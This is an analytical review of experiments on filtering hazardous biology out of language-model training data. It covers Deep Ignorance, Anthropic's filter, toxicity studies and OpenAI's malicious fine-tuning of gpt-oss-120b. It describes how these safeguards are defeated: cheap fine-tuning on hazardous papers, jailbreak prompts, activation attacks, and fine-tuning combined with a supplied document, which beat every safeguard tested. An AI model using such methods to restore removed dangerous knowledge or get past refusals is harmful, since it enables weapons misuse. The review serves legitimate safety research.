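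Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones. This is quite plausible, because some version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote every document in the test set as an answer to an exam question, and web pages are much messier. They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt, whereas a model trained on labelled examples can learn distinctions that nobody wrote down. There may also be a simpler cause. If Sonnet reviewed only the documents that the small model had flagged, it could only return documents to the training text, so the two-step filter must have removed less than the small model alone. That would explain a weak effect but not a rise, which may be noise.

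The team also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched what the filter was supposed to remove. This checks the filter's precision, but it cannot reveal harmful documents that the filter missed, which a model can still learn from.

### A fall from 33.7% to 30.8%

Filtering makes a dataset smaller, and a model trained on less text does worse at most things. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples. The filtered model therefore trained on some documents that the unfiltered model did not, but these should have made little difference if they were ordinary.

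At the threshold the team selected, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Guessing earns 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8 points above it. The chance-corrected score is

$$S = \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

Anthropic reports this as a 33% relative reduction. It amounts to 2.9 points, or about three questions in every hundred.

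The fall is probably real. If the margins are standard errors, it is about five times the standard error of the difference, which is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57 points. The relative reduction is much less certain because its denominator is so small. If each accuracy were off by 0.4 points, in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%. The team also chose the threshold after testing several on the same questions, which tends to favour one that scored well by chance.

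Both models had little knowledge of the subject. They scored well below the 46% that always picking the longest answer gets on WMDP's biology questions. The experiment is good evidence that the classifier finds text from which models learn WMDP answers, but poor evidence of what the same filter would do to a model with enough knowledge to be dangerous.

The estimate that the filter removed a third of the model's knowledge could be too low or too high. Some of the 8.7 points may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, which filtering would not remove. If 3 of them did, knowledge would account for only 5.7 points, and the filter would have removed half of it. A stronger model might work out some answers from general science, which a weak model can hardly do, and so lose a smaller share of its score. GPT-4 scored 82.2% on WMDP-Bio, and removing a third of its score above chance would still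 leave it at about 63%.

### The *Deep Ignorance* filter

O'Brien and colleagues relied mainly on a list of terms to check about 410 million web documents. To build the list, they had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, go through 15,231 papers from the WMDP forget set and extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The same model then judged whether each term, taken by itself, was relevant to biological risk. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers came from the forget set, which left 6,178 terms.

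The filter flags any document that contains two or more terms from its list. Many of these terms are routine in medicine and biology. A random sample that the team published includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", so the filter could easily flag an article about vaccination. In tests on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of those that were hazardous by the team's definition, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged met that definition. Its precision on the real web must be lower, because more than a third of the test documents were hazardous, and such documents are much rarer online.

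A second stage can correct some of these mistakes. ModernBERT-Large, a small classifier, estimates the probability that each flagged document contains proxy knowledge. A page of public-health advice might contain two of the terms and go to the classifier, while a biography of Albert Camus would normally go straight into the training text.

The team trained this classifier on 198,184 documents. The WMDP papers are nearly all scientific articles, and the same knowledge can appear online in other forms, so the team had a smaller Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also used about 75,000 web documents that Llama 3.3 had labelled.

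They set the classifier to be extremely cautious, removing a document if the estimated probability that any part of it was hazardous exceeded 0.0105, or about 1%. With a more ordinary threshold of 0.5, the word list and classifier together removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the word list alone. By the classifier's estimate, about eight in nine of the documents that the word list removed were probably harmless.

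O'Brien and colleagues trained their models in two phases. The first used 500 billion tokens of web text. The second, which they call annealing, used another 50 billion tokens with a larger share of academic papers and examples of instructions. They mainly report on two versions of the filter:

- The *strong filter* uses the word list alone in both phases. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second.
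- The *weak filter* treats the first phase in the same way, but in the second phase the classifier reviews what the list has flagged. It removed 4.96% of the documents in the second phase, and the team replaced them with flagged documents that the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of science similar.

The weak filter is therefore just as strict as the strong one for ten-elevenths of the training text.

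Filtering added little to the cost of training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as

$$C = 8.32 \times P \times D = 8.32 \times (6.86 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.14 \times 10^{22}$$

where P is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and 8.32 is the number of operations per weight and token that they measured. Using the classifier in both phases took about 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the training run, and the weak filter took 0.61%. Half of the larger figure went on having a Llama model write the synthetic documents. The share should shrink for bigger models, because a model with ten times as many weights needs ten times as much computation for the same text, while filtering that text costs the same as before.

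### What the filtered models knew

All the models had the same 6.9-billion-weight design and training settings, and each trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models went through their text slightly more than once to reach that total. The team trained only until the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, and used the rest of its computing budget for the filtering experiments.

The table gives the scores before anyone attacked the models or trained them further. The chance-corrected scores are calculated from the reported accuracies.

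| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter | S, strong | S, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP-Bio (1,273) | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Questions that models can guess from the options (405) | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Robust subset (868) | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Cloze version (1,076) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | −0.05 | 0.16 |

On the cloze version, where the model cannot see the answer options, the filtered models score at or barely above chance. On the multiple-choice versions, they score above chance by about half as much as the unfiltered model does.

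These differences are too large to be an accident of which questions are on the test. The standard error of an accuracy a on n questions is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

or about 1.6 points for a model that scores 35% on the robust subset. Both filtered models are more than eight points below the unfiltered one. The gap between the two filters is under a point on that subset and about two points on the cloze version, too small to show which filter is better. O'Brien and colleagues also give 35.4% in another place for the strong filter on the robust subset. Four combinations of word list and classifier all scored between 34.0% and 36.8% on the robust subset and between 24.4% and 26.8% on the cloze version, so the main result does not depend much on the exact recipe.

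The filtered models may do better on multiple-choice questions because they still have some of the knowledge and can recognise a right answer that they could not produce. They may also rule out wrong options using general biology, or exploit patterns in how people write such questions. O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtering had lowered scores by removing so many exam-like documents that the models were unfamiliar with the format. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from other subjects, after removing any that the word list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the robust subset and the gap between them stayed at nearly ten points, so the filtered model's lower score comes from missing knowledge and not from a lack of practice.

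Filtering out virology also lowered scores on the 405 guessable questions by 17 to 24 points. If models answered these questions only by exploiting the answer options, filtering should hardly have mattered, so the unfiltered model must have known the answers to many of them. This supports the suspicion that the robust subset leaves out some good questions.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether teaching a model false biology would work even better than teaching it none. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of the WMDP forget papers. One was subtle enough that a non-expert would not notice the changes, and the other was altered so drastically that the text kept returning to high-school cell biology. The team mixed these documents into the second phase of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio.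 False statements should not teach a model true facts, so the team suspects that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to exploit patterns in the questions. If so, a model can gain a few points on WMDP-Bio without learning anything hazardous.

Before any further training, circuit breaking applied to the unfiltered model lowered multiple-choice scores more than filtering did, but filtering lowered scores on the cloze version slightly more. Filtering has the advantage when someone trains the models further, because that quickly undoes circuit breaking. Either filter changed average scores on four general tests by less than two points.

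### Comparing the two experiments

| | Anthropic | EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Target | CBRN content | Proxy knowledge in biology |
| Filter | Small language model that scores every document | Word list, with or without a classifier |
| F1 on labelled documents | 0.94 | 0.61 to 0.73 for the word list |
| Documents removed | Not published | 8.42% in the first phase |
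| Text that made up the difference | Other documents from a larger pool | Repeated documents, plus approved ones for the weak filter |
| Unfiltered model's accuracy | 33.7% on WMDP | 52.8% on WMDP-Bio |
| Filtered model's accuracy | 30.8% | 39.9% (strong), 41.2% (weak) |
| Chance-corrected score | 0.67 | 0.54 (strong), 0.58 (weak) |

*Deep Ignorance* is stronger evidence than Anthropic's result that filtering removes knowledge, because its unfiltered model scored 27.8 points above chance, compared with 8.7 for Anthropic's. Filtering therefore had about three times as much room to lower the score. Anthropic's result adds some support because a different team using a different filter found an effect in the same direction.

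A crude word list cut the score by a larger share than a classifier with a much higher F1 did. The two teams measured F1 on different documents, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but F1 is also the wrong measure for this purpose because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. When a filter misses a harmful document, the model trains on it, whereas wrongly removing a harmless document matters little if the collection has many others like it. A word list with 98% recall and poor precision can therefore be a good filter. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised by how little the loss of so much text harmed their models, and concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much, though someone who needs the model for virology might disagree.

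Chen and colleagues chose a filtering threshold at which their general tests showed no significant drop, and a stricter one might have removed more knowledge. Without knowing how much text their filter removed, nobody can say how much of the difference between the two results comes from the quality of the filters and how much from their strictness.

Overlap with the WMDP test may make both filters look more effective than they are. O'Brien and colleagues built their word list from the WMDP forget set, and Chen and colleagues ranked their classifiers on answers to the WMDP questions. O'Brien and colleagues also created a second test of 1,000 questions, on which the filtered models scored close to chance when they had no documents to consult. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote those questions from abstracts in the same forget set, so the test is not an independent check. Questions written by people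 who had never seen the WMDP papers would be a much better check.

### Why filtering works for facts but may not for tendencies

Filtering has worked less well on toxic text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) graded web text from 0, the safest, to 5, and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures of it. They gave the models some refusal training, fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, and then measured how often they complied with harmful requests. The model trained only on text graded 0 complied 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on raw web text.

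Adding text worked better than removing it. When Maini and colleagues included milder harmful documents rewritten to explain the risks, compliance fell to 33.6%. Invented conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request brought it down to 25.1%, and educational texts about why such requests are wrong to 20.0%. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

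Kenneth Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the WMDP team, went further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* and added toxic text on purpose. They trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum notorious for abuse. As expected, models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic. On a toxicity test scored from 0 to 100, the model trained on clean text scored 41.4 and the one with 10% 4chan text scored 49.5.

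The 4chan model became the less toxic of the two after *steering*, which shifts a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. Weak steering reduced the clean model's toxicity to 36.3 and the 4chan model's to 16.3, and the two models predicted ordinary text almost equally well. Strong steering reduced the scores to 19.8 and 2.6, though it damaged the 4chan model's general language ability more. Standard post-training methods also worked better on models that had seen some toxic text, but the benefit of adding more declined beyond about 10% toxic text.

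Kenneth Li and colleagues explain this with a measure they call *entanglement*. A model represents a feature of text, such as toxicity, roughly as a direction in its activations. If v_i is the direction for feature i, with length one, the feature's entanglement is

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A feature's entanglement is 0 when its direction is at right angles to every other feature's direction, and 1 when it lies along the same line as one of them. A model has more features than dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. In a small artificial model, the team found that a feature became less entangled as the model saw more examples of it. A model that has seen a lot of toxic text may therefore have a clearer direction for toxicity, which developers can suppress without disturbing much else.

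O'Brien and colleagues reconcile these findings with their own by hypothesizing that filtering works for precise facts, which they call *knowledge*, but not for general tendencies, which they call *propensities*. Propensities include rudeness, willingness to comply with harmful requests, and loyalty to a set of principles. A model can be abusive using words and attitudes that appear throughout ordinary text, so removing the worst examples still leaves it able to be abusive.

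Filtering should work best for knowledge that a model cannot infer from the rest of its training data, and badly for whatever a capable model can work out. For example, a model that has read the rules of chess and many games, but nothing on openings, cannot work out that a particular sequence of moves is called the Sicilian Defence, because people chose the name, though it might well work out that moving a central pawn early is a good idea. The *Deep Ignorance* models are too weak to show how much hazardous biology a stronger model could infer in this way.

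The two kinds of filtering also have different aims: one is meant to make a model polite, and the other to make it unable to write dangerous protocols. A polite model needs to recognise abuse to avoid it, and examples of abuse help with that. But a model doesn't need to recognise a dangerous protocol to be unable to write one.

O'Brien and colleagues tested part of their explanation on two models from Maini and colleagues, one unfiltered and one trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful material. They trained both further on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to this training, and it was much more vulnerable than the unfiltered one to attacks that put examples in the prompt. This fits the explanation, but the models were small, and the filter, the models and the test all differed from those in the biology experiments.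 A fairer comparison would remove both toxic text and hazardous biology from the same collection and measure what happened to each in models of the same size.

The distinction is probably not as sharp as O'Brien and colleagues make it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that filtering text about AI out of the training data made models behave in misaligned ways less often, so filtering can change a tendency too. Adding good examples worked far better than filtering alone, as in the work of Maini and colleagues. This suggests a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which filtering may shift a tendency a little in either direction, while the right training text can shift it a lot.

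A biology filter might also affect a model's willingness to help, because a model that has seen little of the subject may be worse at recognising a dangerous request. This could matter if a user supplies the missing information in the prompt.

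## How filtered models hold up under fine-tuning and with documents supplied

Anyone who has a filtered model's weights can train it on the missing hazardous material, and anyone who can prompt it can paste in documents containing that material. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models of 6.9 billion weights in both ways. For comparison, they ran the same tests on the unfiltered model and on copies of it with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Some of these copies also had *latent adversarial training*, which disturbs a model's activations to draw out unwanted answers while teaching the model not to give them.

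### Ten thousand steps on hazardous papers

In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model for about 10,000 steps on the WMDP forget set, the collection of biology papers behind many of the test questions. This came to 305 million tokens, or two passes through about 80,000 examples. They ran four attacks on each model and plotted the average. Of the ten earlier studies they list that tried to restore dual-use biology in models of at least a billion weights, the longest attack took 3,000 steps and used 1,000 examples.

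Circuit breaking failed early in the attack, even though it started with lower multiple-choice scores than filtering. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as the post-training safeguards.

The filtered models regained some of the missing ability from the papers, but not all of it. In their blog post about the work, O'Brien and colleagues write that every model improved under attack, but the filtered ones stayed noticeably worse than the unfiltered one.

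Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same experiment differently. They write that it takes up to 10,000 steps "to recover the lost performance". That wording suggests a full recovery, which the curves do not support if the comparison is with an unfiltered model given the same extra training. Several of these researchers work at the AI Security Institute, which also took part in *Deep Ignorance*.

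The two teams may be judging recovery by different standards. In their own experiments, Maiwald and colleagues count a model as recovered once it matches the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model too, and its scores rose. A filtered model could therefore reach the unfiltered model's original score and still trail its new one. The original score is the relevant standard if the unfiltered model was already dangerous, while the remaining gap measures what an attacker loses by starting from the filtered model.

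A separate experiment on the *Deep Ignorance* models gives some idea of the size of that gap. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), after a much shorter attack of 293 steps, the unfiltered model scored 60.0% on WMDP-Bio questions held back from training, and a filtered model scored 45.3%. The chance-corrected score is

$$S = \frac{45.3 - 25}{60.0 - 25} \approx 0.58$$

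Before any attack, the two main filtered models scored 0.54 and 0.58 on the full set of questions. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests that a short attack raises both models' accuracy without closing much of the gap between them.

### What 305 million tokens cost

The attack was small next to the original training run:

$$\frac{3.05 \times 10^{8}}{5.5 \times 10^{11}} \approx 0.055\%$$

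This is about one token for every 1,800 in the original run. O'Brien and colleagues concede that it is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. They point out that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment, code and skill to run thousands more at very little extra cost.

Maiwald and colleagues put a price on it. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which they take to be the total for all four runs. One run then costs

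$$\frac{17 \times 2}{4} \times \$5 \approx \$43$$

at $5 per processor-hour. They round this up to $50 and conclude that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100. If each run had taken 17 hours, the figure would be $170. The cheaper reading is probably right, because the original training run took about 15,600 processor-hours, and one 1,800th of that is just under nine hours.

The fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran costs $50. It left the filtered models behind the unfiltered one, so it did not fully reverse the safeguard. An attack ten times as large would still cost only about $500, although training repeatedly on the same papers would presumably bring smaller and smaller gains.

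O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main obstacle is likely to be getting good training text. They note that Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP questions and datasets, and take this as a sign that an attacker could need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time to collect suitable text. Truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble than the fairly harmless papers in WMDP. Maiwald and colleagues accept part of this, since they assume in their estimate that the attacker already has a suitable dataset. They add that some people may not know how to fine-tune a language model.

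The $200,000 figure is a weak basis for the argument. It covers the exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, as well as the papers. The papers in the forget set were already published, so the only expense for the text itself was choosing it. However, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text their filter removed, which suggests they thought a ready-made collection would be useful to people who would misuse it.

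Novices, whom companies worry most about helping, would struggle to judge which papers matter, while experts could choose the papers but need the model less. This favours filtering, but only while each attacker has to work alone. If one capable person restores the filtered knowledge to an open-weight model and publishes the result, everyone else can download it for free. The difficulty of the first attack would then matter much more than the average difficulty, and filtering would delay misuse more than prevent it.

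### Fine-tuning on harmless text

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the training with Wikipedia articles in place of the biology papers. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

The circuit-broken models must have had most of the knowledge all along, as in the earlier experiments that used unrelated text to restore what RMU had suppressed. The filtered models had no such hidden knowledge for the training to restore.

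This result also matters when no one is attacking the model. Companies often fine-tune open models on their own documents, and a safeguard protects very little if it disappears when a law firm trains a model on its contracts. An attacker can also undo such a safeguard with freely available text.

Developers of private models could use such tests too. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier proposals to treat resistance to many kinds of tampering as evidence that a model lacks an ability. A company would have a stronger case that its model cannot help with a weapon if the model still failed after fine-tuning than if it merely declined to answer.

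### Slow relearning is weak evidence of missing knowledge

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* challenges the inference that a model lacks knowledge if it relearns it slowly. Two sets of weights can give exactly the same answers and still respond differently to training. The experimenters changed the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model's weights without changing its behaviour, then ran the same 293-step attack. The altered model scored 42.7% on the held-back questions, compared with 60.0% for the original unfiltered model and 45.3% for the filtered one, even though it had trained on all the hazardous text. A change of the same kind to the filtered model brought its accuracy on the attack's training questions level with the unfiltered model's.

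The paper's theoretical point is that removing information and slowing relearning are separate achievements. Suppose that a filter is perfect, and that the remaining text D_S is statistically independent of the hazardous text D_H. The weights θ then contain no information about the hazardous text:

$$I(\theta;\, D_H) = 0$$

This does not show how many steps it takes to teach the model that text afterwards. A model that reads general biology well could learn virology quickly without having seen any before. In practice, ordinary biology overlaps with the hazardous kind, so the two kinds of text are not independent and a real filter cannot reach zero either.

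The objection is a serious one for the fine-tuning curves, but it is limited to particular runs about a thirty-fourth as long as the main attack, and a longer attack might shrink the effect. It does not affect the filtered models' scores before any attack, which were near chance on the cloze questions and are more direct evidence that the models lack the knowledge. The curves show how the models responded to particular attacks, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack might recover more.

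Other pretraining methods may resist fine-tuning better than filtering does. *DETER* (2026) describes experiments in which training suppressed medical knowledge on a subset of the medical documents, instead of only leaving documents out. Restoring the models' ability to predict medical papers then took substantially more fine-tuning than after filtering or RMU, and general performance changed little. The gap grew sharply at 521 million weights, but that is still a small model and the experiments concerned ordinary medicine, so it is unknown whether the advantage would hold for virology in a large model.

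### Attacks that leave the weights alone

O'Brien and colleagues also tried attacks that only change the prompt or the activations. The table compares filtering with circuit breaking on all the tests.

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on hazardous papers | Scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's | Failed early |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | No change | Failed quickly |
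| 16 sample questions with answers in the prompt | Better than no safeguard | Better than filtering |
| Automated search for a prompt that gets past the safeguard | Better on average | Worse on average |
| Interference with activations | Better on the cloze version | Better on multiple choice, with latent adversarial training |
| Document containing the answer in the prompt | Answered well | Largely blocked the answer |
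| Fine-tuning, then a document containing the answer | Failed | Failed |

Interfering with activations was surprisingly effective against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but much less so on the cloze version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it worked through general tricks for picking the right option, which is plausible because filtering out virology does not remove test-taking skill.

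Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to attacks that used sample questions or interfered with their activations, and may have helped slightly against fine-tuning. Filtering and circuit breaking each cover some of the other's weaknesses, which is the usual reason for combining safeguards (*defence in depth*).

### The open-book test

The filtered models' most obvious weakness is that they can still use information from documents they are given. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues used the 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. In the *closed-book* version, a model sees only the question and the four options. In the *open-book* version, it also sees the abstract that contains the answer. They say they wanted questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it.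 However, they prompted Claude to write challenging, PhD-level questions that required solid background knowledge even with the paper at hand.

When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed facts about viruses from the training data, but a model that has learned English and general biology can find a fact in a paragraph. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking were less likely to give the right answer even when the abstract contained it, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, whether or not it has seen that text before.

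No combination of safeguards held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given the open-book test. Fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking, and the document then makes up for what the filter removed. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore complement each other only against someone who tries one attack at a time, and an attacker who has the weights can use both in turn.

The test probably overstates how much a supplied document would help a real attacker. The model gets one short abstract that contains the answer and only has to choose from four options. Someone planning an attack would have to find the right documents among many, notice when they disagree, and turn them into a procedure that works. But the tested models are weak, and a leading model could do far more with many papers.

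Circuit breaking also has a drawback that counts as a success on this test. A vaccine researcher who asks a circuit-broken model to summarise a virology paper may get the same useless answer as an attacker. This would barely affect scores on general tests such as MMLU, which don't involve reading virology papers.

### Teaching the models false biology

O'Brien and colleagues added false versions of the WMDP papers to the last phase of training. They reasoned that a model with the wrong facts might resist attacks even better than one without the right facts, because the attacker would also have to correct its errors. Anthropic researchers had earlier implanted false beliefs in a model by training it on synthetic documents.

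The false papers seemed to make the filtered models slightly slower to learn from the hazardous papers, but only when tested with multiple-choice questions. They didn't help against any other attack, and sometimes they made the models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude write compliant but wrong answers to harmful requests, and trained the small models from Maini and colleagues on them. This did little to stop those models from complying with harmful requests, whereas circuit breaking worked well on the same models.

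O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents familiarised the models with the test's vocabulary. They also suggest that the false papers failed because Claude rewrote each one separately. One paper might give a protein one function and the next another, so the models never saw a consistent false account to learn. Consistent falsehoods might work better, but they would be difficult to maintain across thousands of papers, and a model that confidently gave medical students false information about viruses would cause other problems.

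### The objection from search tools

The open-book result matters more as models become *agents*, systems that use tools such as web search to carry out tasks. An agent that can look up a fact has less need to have learned it in training. This objection is especially strong against filtering because the filter removes text collected from the public web, where an agent can still find most of it.

An Anthropic employee who works on safeguards against misuse has given this as one reason the company decided that filtering was the wrong approach to chemical and biological weapons. According to the employee, narrow filters had relatively small effects on what the models could do, broader ones had mixed results, and a filter broad enough to work would probably have made the models much less useful to scientists. Anthropic also tried filtering what models found with their tools, but this did not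 give it enough assurance. The company relies instead on classifiers, which it can update when people find new jailbreaks.

This account is useful because it comes from inside a company that had the means to run the experiments, but it is hard to weigh against *Deep Ignorance* because Anthropic has not published them. Outsiders cannot tell how large the models were, how the filters worked, or whether the company replaced the text it removed with harmless biology. The account is less favourable to filtering than that of Chen and colleagues, who found that filtering could reduce harmful knowledge with no significant loss elsewhere. Both could be true if filtering lowers quiz scores more easily than it lowers a capable model's ability to help someone cause harm.

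In a stronger version of the objection, the filter is perfect, but the developer must still prevent the model from using hazardous information it finds, either by training it not to or by monitoring what it reads and writes. A developer who could do that reliably would not need the filter.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if an agent can find hazardous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, so the model probably adds little uplift. This is right if the model only retrieves documents. It is less convincing if the model also explains them, works out which ones apply and spots errors, since a novice is likely to find those things harder than searching. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives the reply some support, because novices with only the internet completed the core tasks about as often as those who also had language models. But the trial was too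 small to rule out a considerable benefit from the models.

The argument that monitoring makes filtering redundant assumes the monitoring is reliable. O'Brien and colleagues expect classifiers to stop most attacks on private models but not all of them. A filter could limit the damage from an attack that gets through, at least if the agent has no web access at the time. Companies can also log and restrict searches, but they cannot see when a model recalls a fact from its weights.

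Monitoring is no alternative to filtering for open-weight models, because the person running the model can turn monitoring off. That person can also connect the model to a search engine, so the objection still applies. Filtering still forces the user to find and supply the material. Whether this is a serious obstacle depends on how much of the danger comes from documents that are easy to find. The open-book test cannot show this, because the model was always given the right document.

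### Documents for vetted users

A filtered model's ability to use supplied documents is less of a weakness when a company controls access to the model, which is why O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a database of the missing material. The company could also train a copy of the filtered model on the removed text and offer that copy only to registered biologists. This should give them more fluent help than a database, but the company would have to protect a second, more dangerous set of weights.

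With a database, unlike with GRAM, somebody who stole the weights would get only the filtered model. But the company couldn't use circuit breaking on the model its trusted users get, because that would stop the model from using the database. It could keep two versions of the model, or rely on classifiers to decide which documents each user's model can read.

It is unclear how well the database would make up for the model's missing knowledge when a working scientist uses it. Finding an answer in an abstract is much easier than the work a virologist would want help with, such as noticing that a result conflicts with one published years earlier. A model that has to look everything up may not search for the right things.

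### The lead author's later reflections

About a year after the paper appeared, O'Brien wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on the forum LessWrong, that his work on the subject demonstrates the risks and includes calls to action, but that he could have made the point clearer. He hoped to write a longer post using the work as a case study in how to make well-intentioned safety research less likely to be "net-negative", or do more harm than good.

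A developer could cite filtered models' resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning as a reason to release a more capable open-weight model, without mentioning that fine-tuning combined with a supplied document defeated every safeguard O'Brien and colleagues tried.

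## OpenAI's test of its own open-weight model

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models for research, and even the unfiltered one had little knowledge of biology by commercial standards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a much stronger model, released after OpenAI filtered its training text. It has 117 billion weights, of which about 5 billion are active for any one token. Training it took 2.1 million processor-hours, more than a hundred times as many as one *Deep Ignorance* model. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. The study is the closest anyone has come to testing a filtered model at commercial scale, although filtering was not its main subject.

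### What OpenAI took out of the training text

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens, with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. The model card mentions one precaution with this text, which is that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's report on the attack, adds that the company cut several biology datasets by about half.

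A filter selects documents by their content, so a fact that appears only in hazardous documents should vanish from the training text if the filter works. Halving a dataset thins it out whatever the documents contain. Suppose a fact appears in k documents and each document has an even chance of staying in. The probability that at least one copy survives is

$$P = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

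which is 50% for a fact that appears once, 97% for one that appears five times and 99.9% for one that appears ten times. Halving can therefore remove obscure facts but hardly ever removes common ones. The model does see the common ones less often, and may learn them less well.

It is also unclear how much biology the cut removed. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI reduced "several" datasets, and elsewhere that gpt-oss had half as much biology text as o4-mini, another OpenAI model. If OpenAI left some biology datasets unchanged, or if the model learned much of its biology from ordinary web pages, the total fell by less than half.

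### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Developers of open-weight models usually report how often the model refuses dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the released version, which an attacker can modify. They therefore did the adversarial fine-tuning themselves, once for biology and once for cybersecurity, and called it "malicious fine-tuning". They wanted to know whether gpt-oss would be more capable than models that were already available, and how much a determined attacker could improve it.

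Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who has technical expertise, good computing infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. At the $5 per processor-hour that Maiwald and colleagues used, a million dollars buys 200,000 hours, about a tenth of the hours used to train gpt-oss. The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models cost around $50. OpenAI also used its own best training methods, and Wallace and colleagues think that assembling some of their data took more expertise than a novice has.

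After a little fine-tuning, the model complied with nearly all unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. OpenAI did not publish the fine-tuned weights.

### How dangerous the model became

OpenAI used four biology tests of its own, and compared the results with the scores of human experts:

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Write full answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with other open models |
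| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that people seldom write down | 80% for the experts' most common answer | Below the experts, one point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in a laboratory procedure that is not online | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, clearly above other open models |

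OpenAI mainly compared its model with o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model that it had judged to be below its High threshold in biology. It used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. The open-weight models in the comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers, and OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get past their refusals.

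Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 on only one of the four tests, and the one-point difference is too small to matter. In the model card, o3 ranks first on that test too, perhaps partly because the card gives results for the released model, while Wallace and colleagues attacked a slightly earlier version.

SecureBio ran four more tests, covering work with particular pathogens, common methods in molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and questions that only a few specialists could answer. The virology test used a text-only subset of 101 questions, because gpt-oss cannot process images. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. But according to OpenAI, SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual red-teaming, placed the fine-tuned model below o3 in reliability and depth.

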